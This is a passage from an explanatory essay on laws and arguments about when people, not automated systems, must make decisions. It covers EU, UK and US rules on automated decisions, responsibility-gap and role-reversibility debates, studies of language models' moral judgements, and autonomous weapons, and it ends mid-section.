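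A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gave applicants a right to more information they can use to challenge a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

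### The proposed EU amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The present article prohibits automated decisions and lists exceptions. The Commission's version set out when such decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, saw this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal also stated that automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

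National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted the new structure. Their first compromise text left out the weakening of Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council's explanatory note from April 2026, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, describes a second compromise that preserved the prohibition and its exceptions but kept part of the Commission's idea in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts interpret the law. Under the recital, a company that relies on the contract exception would not have to show that only a machine could have made the decision.

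This clarification could matter more than the wording of the prohibition. People who apply for loans, insurance policies and jobs are all seeking a contract. If a lender may automate refusals that its staff could have handled, the exception could cover much of what the article now prohibits. Applicants would still have the right to human intervention after the decision.

A joint draft report from two European Parliament committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists changes from that position, none of which concerns Article 22. Negotiations can begin only after Parliament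 adopts its own position, which it had not done when the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin published *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) on 24 November. Until the institutions agree on a change, Article 22 still applies as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

### The United Kingdom's replacement rules

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since relaxed Article 22 further than the Commission proposed. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system that depends on safeguards. The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

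A British lender may now refuse a loan automatically without the applicant's consent and without showing that automation is necessary, if it uses no sensitive data and has an ordinary legal basis for processing the data it does use. It must tell the applicant about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If it uses any sensitive data, it needs either her explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest.

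The Act also defines "solely". A decision falls under the rules if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The Act does not define "meaningful", but a minister may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count. The data protection regulator opened a consultation on its draft guidance in March 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May found the draft dense because it has to cover so many scenarios.

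The Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. For them, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The rules would therefore not cover a decision that an officer could have changed, even if the officer never looked at the file. The police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This protects a suspect who cannot ask for human review because she does not know that a machine made the decision.

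### Human oversight under the AI Act

The GDPR mainly regulates organisations that use personal data. The EU's AI Act also regulates the companies that build AI systems. Under its Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, managing workers, assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and helping judges to interpret facts and law. The people in charge must be able to:

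- understand the system's abilities and limits, and interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system.

A bank or employer that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not give an applicant a right to a human decision. A lender might be able to comply by having a trained analyst monitor thousands of applications and intervene when approvals suddenly fall in one city. The analyst could catch a fault that a clerk reading one file at a time would miss, but would probably never read an applicant's letter explaining a drop in income last year. The article does require people to check individual results from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. In most cases, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone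 acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Parliament and the Council agreed in May to delay them, as the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports, and formally adopted the delay in June. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles*. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit and employment, and the later one to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

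### California's rules on discipline and dismissal

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and states have mostly legislated for one kind of decision at a time. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 (full text in CalMatters' *SB 947*, 2026). It applies to public and private employers that use an automated decision system. The act defines this as a process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, which assists or replaces "human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affects people.

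An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. In making the decision, the employer may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

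Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded long idle periods. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same idle periods and may believe this corroborates the recommendation. A reviewer who talks to the packer's supervisor may learn that the scanner kept losing its connection. The statute appears to permit either check. However, an article in the National Law Review advises employers to train reviewers and confirm that they can verify each tool's output independently, which would make checking the log alone hard to defend as good practice.

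An employer that relied primarily on the system must also give the employee a separate notice in plain language when it tells her about the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result, and it must name a contact person. She may request a description of her own data that the system used. An earlier draft would have given her a copy of the previous twelve months of data, which would have made a faulty scanner easier to spot.

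These duties do not apply if an employer gives the output some weight but relies mainly on other evidence. The statute does not define "primarily", so employers have a reason to describe their systems as minor influences. The burden of proof should make this harder, because once someone has shown that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the Act's requirements.

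The ban on sole reliance does not cover hiring, promotion or the allocation of shifts. Employers still may not use a system to break employment or civil rights law, to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it.

#### Gig workers and enforcement

The Act also leaves out gig workers, such as drivers who find passengers through an app, because it uses the word "employee". No clause names them, although another article in the National Law Review calls the exclusion a specific carve-out. The California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) shows that in March 2026 the bill still covered "deactivation", in which a platform closes a worker's account. Legislators later replaced "worker" with "employee" in most places and removed deactivation from the employer's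 duties, although the clause on proof still mentions it. The Act defines employing as engaging someone or allowing them to work, so a driver could still argue that she is legally an employee, but she might have to win that argument before anyone considered how the platform had treated her.

The Uber drivers in Amsterdam did not face this obstacle, because the GDPR protects anyone whose personal data a company processes, regardless of their contract. The EU's directive on platform work is stricter, as it requires member states to make it law by December 2026 that only a human may decide to suspend or close a platform worker's account.

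California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce SB 947, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. An earlier draft let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that provision. According to the National Law Review, employees can still sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties under the Private Attorneys General Act, a California law covering breaches of the labour code. They cannot claim lost wages or compensation for emotional distress under SB 947. Some proceedings allow injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees, so an employer risks more than the $500 penalty. But an employee who lost her job because nobody checked the scanner has little to gain from enforcing the Act. A similar federal bill would let workers claim actual damages or up to $20,000 per violation, but it is unlikely to advance, according to the article.

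A trade union may also waive the Act in a collective agreement, provided the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management.

### Medical insurance denials

Laws on medical insurance generally require more of the reviewer, and some specify her qualifications. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or modify treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. She must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. If the insurer uses AI in the process, the tool must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

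Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. That source could be a nurse or an outside contractor as well as a computer program, so the director also may not simply sign what a colleague has written.

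Other states use different wording. Nebraska does not allow an AI algorithm to be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer could argue that a doctor's quick confirmation was a second basis. Texas prohibits automated systems from making such a denial even in part, although insurers may use them for administrative support and to detect fraud.

A 2023 ProPublica report illustrates the need for individual review. It described doctors at the insurer Cigna rejecting batches of claims that a computer had flagged, and calculated that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was accurate, a law that only required a licensed doctor to approve each denial would have changed nothing, because licensed doctors were already approving them.

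The Arizona and Texas rules apply only to denials, so an insurer may still let a machine approve treatment. Doctors can then spend their time on cases where a mistake could leave a patient without care, and patients with simple requests can get a quick answer. This works for insurance because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. It would be less suitable for gun licences, where a wrong approval could lead to someone else's death.

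Like Illinois's therapy law, these statutes restrict certain work to licensed professionals. Much of the argument for them is about competence. A doctor, for example, may notice that a patient's history makes the standard treatment dangerous. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement also means that a particular person has to answer for the denial, which would matter even if a program made fewer mistakes than that person.

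### Decisions reserved to judges

France has restricted automated judging since 1978. Under Article 47 of its data protection act, a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Unlike Article 22, this rule omits the word "solely", so a French judge would break it by basing a sentence on a program's prediction that the defendant would reoffend, even if she had considered the prediction carefully.

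The Supreme Court of Wisconsin was more permissive in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consider a reoffending score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment program, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court worried that a score might be inaccurate or carry too much weight, and it required written warnings about the score's limits. The French rule would apply even to an accurate score, so the rule is closer to a standing reason.

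The French rule is also narrow. It does not cover a program that searches earlier judgments or estimates compensation for a broken leg, because neither evaluates anyone's personality. The preamble to the AI Act is broader, stating that AI may support judges but that final decision-making must remain a human activity.

In England and Wales, the judiciary has issued guidance on how judges may use AI, most recently in October 2025. Judges remain personally responsible for material produced in their name. The guidance says AI may be useful for summarising text and administrative work, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. It warns that AI tools may invent cases. Judges who follow the guidance do not generally have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment.

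Some of this advice reflects the weaknesses of particular tools and may soon be out of date. The principle that judges are personally responsible for their decisions should last longer, but the guidance relies largely on judges to hold themselves to it. A litigant who reads a judgment cannot easily tell whether the judge read all of the evidence or only a machine's summary. She can appeal if the reasons are inadequate, but reasons based on a well-written summary could look adequate.

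### Deciding, corroborating and being available on request

| Law | What a person has to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, where no exception applies | Take a real part in the decision | Before it takes effect |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent exception | Reconsider the decision if asked | Afterwards |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D, without sensitive data | Reconsider the decision if asked | Afterwards |
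| AI Act Article 14 | Oversee the system and intervene if necessary | During use |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate an output on which the employer primarily relies | Before the employer uses it for discipline or dismissal |
| California SB 1120 | Determine medical necessity, with suitable qualifications | Before the insurer denies, delays or modifies treatment |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Review the case and use independent medical judgement | Before the insurer denies it |
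| French Article 47 | Judge behaviour without basing the decision on an automated personality assessment | Before judgment |

A right to human intervention on request is the cheapest of these protections for an organisation, because most people never ask. Staff also spend their time on people who believe something has gone wrong, and who often know facts the system lacked. But an applicant has to understand that a machine refused her, know her rights and have the confidence to complain, and people in serious difficulty may be the least able to do this. If a bank takes three weeks to reverse a refusal, the applicant may also have already lost the house she wanted to buy.

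Corroboration helps people who never complain, because the employer has to arrange it in every qualifying case. Its weakness is that the reviewer starts with a conclusion and looks for support. The packer's supervisor might never have thought of dismissing her, but once a system has recommended it, the reviewer will probably find something in a long personnel file that seems to support it. A duty to decide avoids part of this problem if the decision-maker forms a view before seeing the recommendation, but none of the laws in the table expressly requires that order. The duty would also be expensive for an insurer with millions of claims, and patients would wait longer if there were too few doctors to read them.

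How much these duties achieve depends on whether the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree, and evidence about nominal review gives reason to doubt that reviewers do. People outside the organisation also need to be able to find out what the reviewer did. SB 947 helps by placing the burden of proof on the employer. In the EU, workers have used their right of access to personal data to get this kind of information. In a case related to the deactivations, six Uber drivers obtained a court order for information about how the company's systems affected their work.

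The Digital Omnibus could make this harder even if Article 22 survives intact. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposed amendments to four earlier workplace cases. They found that an employer could have resisted a request for data by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. A driver who suspected that nobody had reviewed her case might then need a lawyer just to obtain the records that would show it.

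## Moral stakes and who answers for the decision

People who defend a right to a human decision often appeal to the decision's moral stakes. A decision may have moral stakes because it could do serious harm, as when an authority takes a child from its parents, or because it blames or punishes someone. It may also have them because it requires a choice between values that facts cannot settle, as when a hospital decides whether to spend its money on a few very ill patients or on many slightly ill ones.

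A decision doesn't seem to need a human just because it could cause serious harm. A missed cancer could kill a patient, but she would presumably want the most accurate reading of her scan, even from a machine. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security specialist Schneier (2025) uses a similar example to separate questions of fact from questions about the right thing to do. He expects people to keep making the fundamental value judgements, while machines apply the resulting rules and send hard cases back to them.

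Many decisions involve both a factual question and a moral one. A parole board has to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, and also decide how much risk justifies another year in prison. A program could make the estimate and leave the choice to the board. But if it recommends release or detention, the program or its designers have also decided how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison.

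### Someone to hold responsible

The best-known argument for a standing reason concerns responsibility:

1. If a decision seriously harms someone, she should be able to hold somebody responsible for it.
2. A machine cannot bear moral or legal responsibility.
3. If a machine learns its behaviour and acts without direction, the people who built and used it may have had too little control to deserve the blame.
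4. So people should not leave such decisions to a machine.

A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces the concern to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that people usually blame a machine's designers or owners because they control how it operates, but that this makes less sense once the machine learns from experience. He concluded that society would have to give up learning machines or accept some harms for which nobody was responsible.

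One bad decision can leave several kinds of responsibility unassigned. Suppose a program wrongly stops a family's benefit and they lose their home. Someone should have had a duty to prevent this, someone should explain publicly what happened, and someone should compensate the family. An agency can assign these duties in advance by appointing an official and setting up a fund. Blame is harder to assign, because everyone involved may have acted reasonably.

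Some philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists. Sven Nyholm argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise without controlling every action, much as they are for people they supervise. Daniel Tigard argues that if no human is a fitting target for blame, the demand for one is mistaken. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the dispute to an older one about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment, should matter to responsibility. Tigard's argument seems inadequate for a public office, because the family wants more than someone to resent, and the office could have organised its work so that somebody was answerable.

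Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps occur but thinks some are welcome. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral claims conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. If a doctor can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, she may follow a sensible rule and still feel that she failed the patient she did not save. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, handing the choice to someone else, or making it and living with the guilt and blame.

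Handing a tragic choice to another person usually just moves the burden to them. Facebook's moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. A machine could make the choice without distress, assuming that current systems can't suffer. But Danaher points out that this relieves people only if nobody traces the responsibility back to them.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even if making it could not be, and that people are often wrong to blame anyone for a tragic choice. A related objection is that organisations will use machines to hide their own responsibility. Danaher would require people to discuss openly beforehand whether a choice is really tragic, and suggests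 social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harm.

Danaher's argument covers fewer decisions than it may appear to. Dividing a hospital budget is often tragic, but stopping a benefit by mistake is not, because no moral claim counted in favour of the mistake. He also says it may sometimes be better if a system does not reveal how it weighed the competing claims. This would be hard to defend in a public hospital, since a patient can't challenge a trade-off that nobody will state. A committee that published its rule in advance could spare the doctor at the bedside much of the burden of choosing without creating a responsibility gap.

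### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect competence reasons to weaken as the technology improves, so they offer a standing reason:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A machine cannot stand trial or serve a sentence.
3. So a machine should not convict or sentence anyone, however accurate it is.

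They call this ideal role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror knows that she could have been the defendant, which should affect how she judges. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), argues that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

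Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. For example, judges who must live under the law they apply have a reason not to make it harsh for everyone else. A machine has no comfortable position to protect, so it may not need this restraint. The reply is weaker if the defendant objects that only an equal has the standing to condemn her.

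The argument is also hard to apply to human judges. A judge with savings and a secure job could in theory face eviction, but she probably never will. If that theoretical possibility is enough, role-reversibility is a weak safeguard, but if judges must have a realistic chance of being in the other person's place, many courts already fall short. The argument seems strongest for punishment by a jury drawn from the whole community. It is much weaker for a parking fine, which hardly condemns the driver.

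### Consideration as an individual

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends what he calls individual justice in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). This is the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has a claim to a decision based on her own case.
2. A statistical model decides by applying patterns from other people's cases.
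3. So individual justice requires human judgement.

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes the related objection that predictive algorithms in court draw their authority from knowledge about populations, while the law has traditionally tried to evaluate the individual carefully. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* adds that tools relying on statistical regularities can mishandle atypical cases.

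One objection is that people generalise too. The Dutch grants official who judged a student's means by his car was applying a bad generalisation. An experienced judge's sense of a case also comes from earlier cases. Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has said that imaginative use of AI could make administration more responsive to individual needs. A language model that processes a driver's whole letter may take more of her circumstances into account than a clerk with two minutes to read it.

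Much of the argument is therefore about competence, and depends on which machine is compared with which official. It may still be true that someone should have asked whether there was a reason to treat this person differently. But even this more limited demand for individual justice can conflict with consistency. One officer might waive a fine for a driver who was visiting her sick mother and another might not, even if both considered the driver in front of them carefully.

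### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) examines four possible justifications for such a right. They concern accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harmful effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right to a human decision.

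Huq limits his argument to decisions that officials make in large numbers and with enough past data for good predictions. This covers welfare, hiring and predictions used in bail and sentencing, but leaves out many matters that courts now settle at trial. He also thinks the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks, because people design a system before it decides anything. The dispute is therefore mostly about when people take part.

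Two of his examples show why accuracy isn't a general reason to prefer human decisions. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. But in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and the people who took over found far fewer defective pipes.

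Huq points out that officials often don't give reasons for their decisions. The police may stop someone in the street without an explicit justification, and the US Supreme Court usually refuses to hear a case without explaining why. On dignity, The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes his observation that a human decision can involve "having one's flaws aired and evaluated by a powerful stranger". For that reason, some people applying for benefits might well prefer to have a machine decide.

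Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to do what it predicted. Huq's idea also covers due process, privacy and equality. He argues that a person judged by a flawed program is usually owed a better program rather than a review by an unreliable human.

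Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that the flaws of human decision-making are not enough to justify replacing it, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq's proposal also works best when there is an outcome to check, such as whether defendants returned for trial. A court can't check in the same way whether a council should have forgiven a debt. Huq concedes that machines may not perform as well on fundamental value choices. His objection to a general right also leaves room for narrower ones, such as the French rule on judging someone's behaviour.

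In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed, whether it was meant to ensure accuracy or protect dignity. He wants the law to focus on human agency rather than human decisions, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop". For example, before installing a system, an employer could agree with its staff on what the system may measure. Such an agreement might have protected a warehouse packer with a faulty scanner better than a reviewer who only checked the scanner's log would have. But it would not satisfy someone who thinks only a person may condemn her.

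### Experiments on moral judgement

Researchers have begun to test how well language models handle moral questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When costs and benefits conflicted with a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing.

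A second study, with 474 people, replicated this result and varied the wording of the questions. Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards answering "no", so reversing a question could reverse their advice. A third study found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, with 491 people for comparison. Based on a comparison of models with and without it, the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot probably caused the biases.

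If a council asked such a model "Should we waive this fine?" and then "Should we enforce this fine?", it might get "no" both times. This inconsistency is a fault on any moral view. The omission bias is harder to assess, because a difference between models and people doesn't show which of them is wrong. The models in these studies are no longer current, so an agency would need to repeat the test on its own system, which takes little effort.

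In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked 900 Americans to evaluate advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, Appiah's *New York Times* column. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

This is evidence about how people judge the advice when they read it. Participants didn't have to live with the results, and neither adviser had to find out whether the person asking had left something out. For public offices, the finding may be more of a warning about officials' review of a model's decisions. If people find a model's moral reasoning more convincing than a philosopher's, an official who reads the model's reasons for refusing a benefit may have trouble noticing a bad reason.

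*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) came closer to an official decision by giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a car accident case from an experiment with 61 federal judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half the time for the judges.

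The models did better if a judge should simply apply the law, but indifference to the defendant could be a defect if the law leaves room for mercy. The experiments can't show how much sympathy a judge ought to have, since that is one of the value choices in dispute. The judges also worked from a prepared file with no real defendant, so the experiments left out hearing witnesses and facing the person being sentenced.

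### One disposition for a whole agency

A bias matters more if every official relies on the same system. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, compares the moral dispositions of AI systems in public administration to those of street-level bureaucrats. She argues that the systems often act as indifferent bureaucrats, and that using them widely can make an agency's moral dispositions too uniform.

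The concern draws on work by the political theorist Bernardo Zacka. Some officials are inclined to help the person in front of them, some look for cheating, and some process files without much feeling either way. Zacka argues that an agency benefits from this mix because colleagues correct and complement each other. If a strict officer refuses a hardship request, a more sympathetic colleague may question it over lunch. If both use a model that leans towards refusal, that conversation is less likely, and an appeal may go to someone who uses the same model.

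Variety also has a drawback, since a driver's chance of a waiver shouldn't depend on who opens her letter. A uniform system avoids this, but losing variety is more serious if nobody notices an error or if those in charge don't want it corrected. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, worry that agencies with fewer independent officials would be less able to resist extreme policies. Giving the AI systems different personalities would not help much, because whoever runs the systems could quickly change them all.

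### Conditions for keeping people accountable

Schmitz and Bryson still think public offices can use AI legitimately. They base their argument on how a bureaucracy holds its staff responsible. Officials can be promoted, dismissed or prosecuted, and they care about this. A developer can make an AI system respond to incentives, but can just as easily remove the response or erase the system's memory. Deleting a faulty system may protect the public, but Schmitz and Bryson think this no more holds the system responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

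They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they wrongly treat a machine as the responsible party. An agency that tells a family "the system decided" may be creating one. Schmitz and Bryson regard this as a result of poor design, which agencies can avoid by meeting three conditions:

- Clear and just lines of accountability lead to people for every decision that involves AI.
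- People can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- The agency introduces AI only where it doesn't weaken either the faithful carrying out of legislation or the long-term stability that public offices provide.

An official can check a program's output without understanding how the model works. If the program marks the points on which two documents disagree, the official can read both and check. This works less well for a discretionary decision. The official can check that the program read a driver's income correctly, but to check whether refusing the driver was appropriate, she has to make much of the judgement herself, so the program saves little time.

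AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend how to rule on disputed unemployment benefits. The tool was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign the decision if she agreed with it and revise it if she didn't, in which case the department would investigate the discrepancy.

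Under Nevada's plan, a named referee signs every ruling and is formally accountable for it. But five minutes may not be enough to read the transcript, and only a referee's disagreement leads to an investigation. Schmitz and Bryson require accountable people to have real discretion as well as something to lose. Someone who can be punished but can't control the system only takes the blame for it. Nevada could improve the plan by also investigating a random sample of the rulings that referees signed unchanged.

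### The decision to use lethal force

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using such weapons would be unjust because nobody would be responsible for the deaths they caused.

A discussion published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre narrows this claim. If officers deploy a weapon knowing it will commit war crimes, they are responsible and there is no gap. A gap is most plausible if they didn't know it could commit them. Even then, an officer who skipped the tests may be to blame for not knowing. The difficult case is a weapon that people tested carefully and used as intended, but that still killed civilians in circumstances nobody foresaw.

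Role-reversibility applies awkwardly to war. Soldiers in opposite trenches face the same danger, but a drone pilot thousands of kilometres away doesn't share the danger of the people she attacks. If the argument requires shared danger, it counts against her too. If it requires only that she could stand trial for what she does, it allows the drone and excludes the autonomous weapon.

Individual consideration also has a limited role, since the law of war lets soldiers attack enemy combatants because of their status, whatever each has done. It matters more when someone is surrendering or may be a civilian. But a machine might one day recognise raised hands more reliably than a frightened soldier does, so this reason for leaving the decision to people depends largely on who is better at the task.

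Proportionality involves a choice between values. The law prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody can measure how many deaths destroying a bridge is worth. This may be a tragic choice in Danaher's sense. But the prospect of having to answer for it is one of the few things that restrains a commander, and civilians would suffer if she were relieved of that responsibility. So Danaher's case for welcoming the accountability gap looks weak here. A reviewer for Jotwell who had argued for closing such gaps around autonomous weapons still welcomed his article as a challenge to the assumption that they should be closed.

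Vredenburgh's concern about uniformity is more serious in an army than in a benefits office. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that orders them to do so has to consider that possibility. It would not have to if it used a thousand identical autonomous weapons. This objection becomes stronger if the weapons are more obedient and reliable.

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have not yet agreed on a treaty. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. A group of government experts has since worked on a draft that would ban those that cannot comply with the law of war and require human judgement and control over the others, as appropriate to the context. The group's mandate was to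 report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

The UN General Assembly can act by majority, but it can't bind countries to a treaty. In November 2025 one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it.

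"Appropriate to the context" does not specify what a person must decide. On a ship under missile attack, an officer may only have time to switch on a defence system, which targets missiles, not people. If an officer switched on a weapon in a town for six hours, the weapon's software would determine who is a fighter, who is surrendering and how much danger to bystanders is acceptable. An officer who approved each attack could make those judgements herself, provided she had time to examine the target and could refuse.

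## Tasks in which the relationship is part of the service

A therapist, a teacher or a child protection worker can do little without spending time with someone, whereas a parking officer can waive a fine without meeting the driver. The relationship that develops may bring out information needed for a decision, or make the person more willing to accept the outcome or act on it. The person may also have a claim to the relationship itself, whatever else it achieves.

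| What the relationship provides | Social work | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | On the fourth visit, a mother admits that she is afraid of her partner | A patient mentions at the door that he has stopped taking his tablets | A pupil explains why she never has her homework on Mondays |
| Willingness | A father joins a parenting course because he trusts the worker who suggested it | A patient agrees to an operation that her own doctor recommends | A boy rewrites an essay for a teacher whose opinion he values |
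| Something the person has a claim to | A child going into foster care has someone beside her who knows her | A dying man has a doctor who sits with him | A pupil has an adult at school who notices how she is |

Information and willingness are competence reasons. Researchers can count how many patients admit to skipping their tablets and how many start taking them again, and a machine might do better on both measures. The claim to a relationship is a standing reason, which holds however well a machine performs. Even if a program had planned the child's move to foster care perfectly, she would still have made the journey without anyone who knew her.

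### Pugh's account of connective labor

The sociologist Allison Pugh calls this kind of work "connective labor" in *The Last Human Job* (2024), for which she interviewed and observed therapists, doctors, teachers, chaplains and others who do it. She uses the term to mean understanding another person and reflecting that understanding back, so that the person feels seen. It depends on both people. A doctor may guess correctly that a patient is frightened, but the work has failed if the patient doesn't recognise himself in what she says.

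Pugh argues that long before employers could buy chatbots, they were weakening connective labor by giving staff scripts, checklists, records to fill in and too many clients. A nurse who reads standard questions from a screen is doing something a machine can copy quite well, so replacing her starts to look reasonable. Dutch lawmakers similarly simplified the speeding fine as they automated it.

Much of Pugh's evidence comes from the people who do the work, and they have an interest in believing that nobody could replace them. A teacher may be sure that she understood a pupil who did not feel understood. To find out whether the relationship matters to the other person, researchers have to ask that person or look at what happens when the relationship is missing.

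### What a caseworker adds to the file

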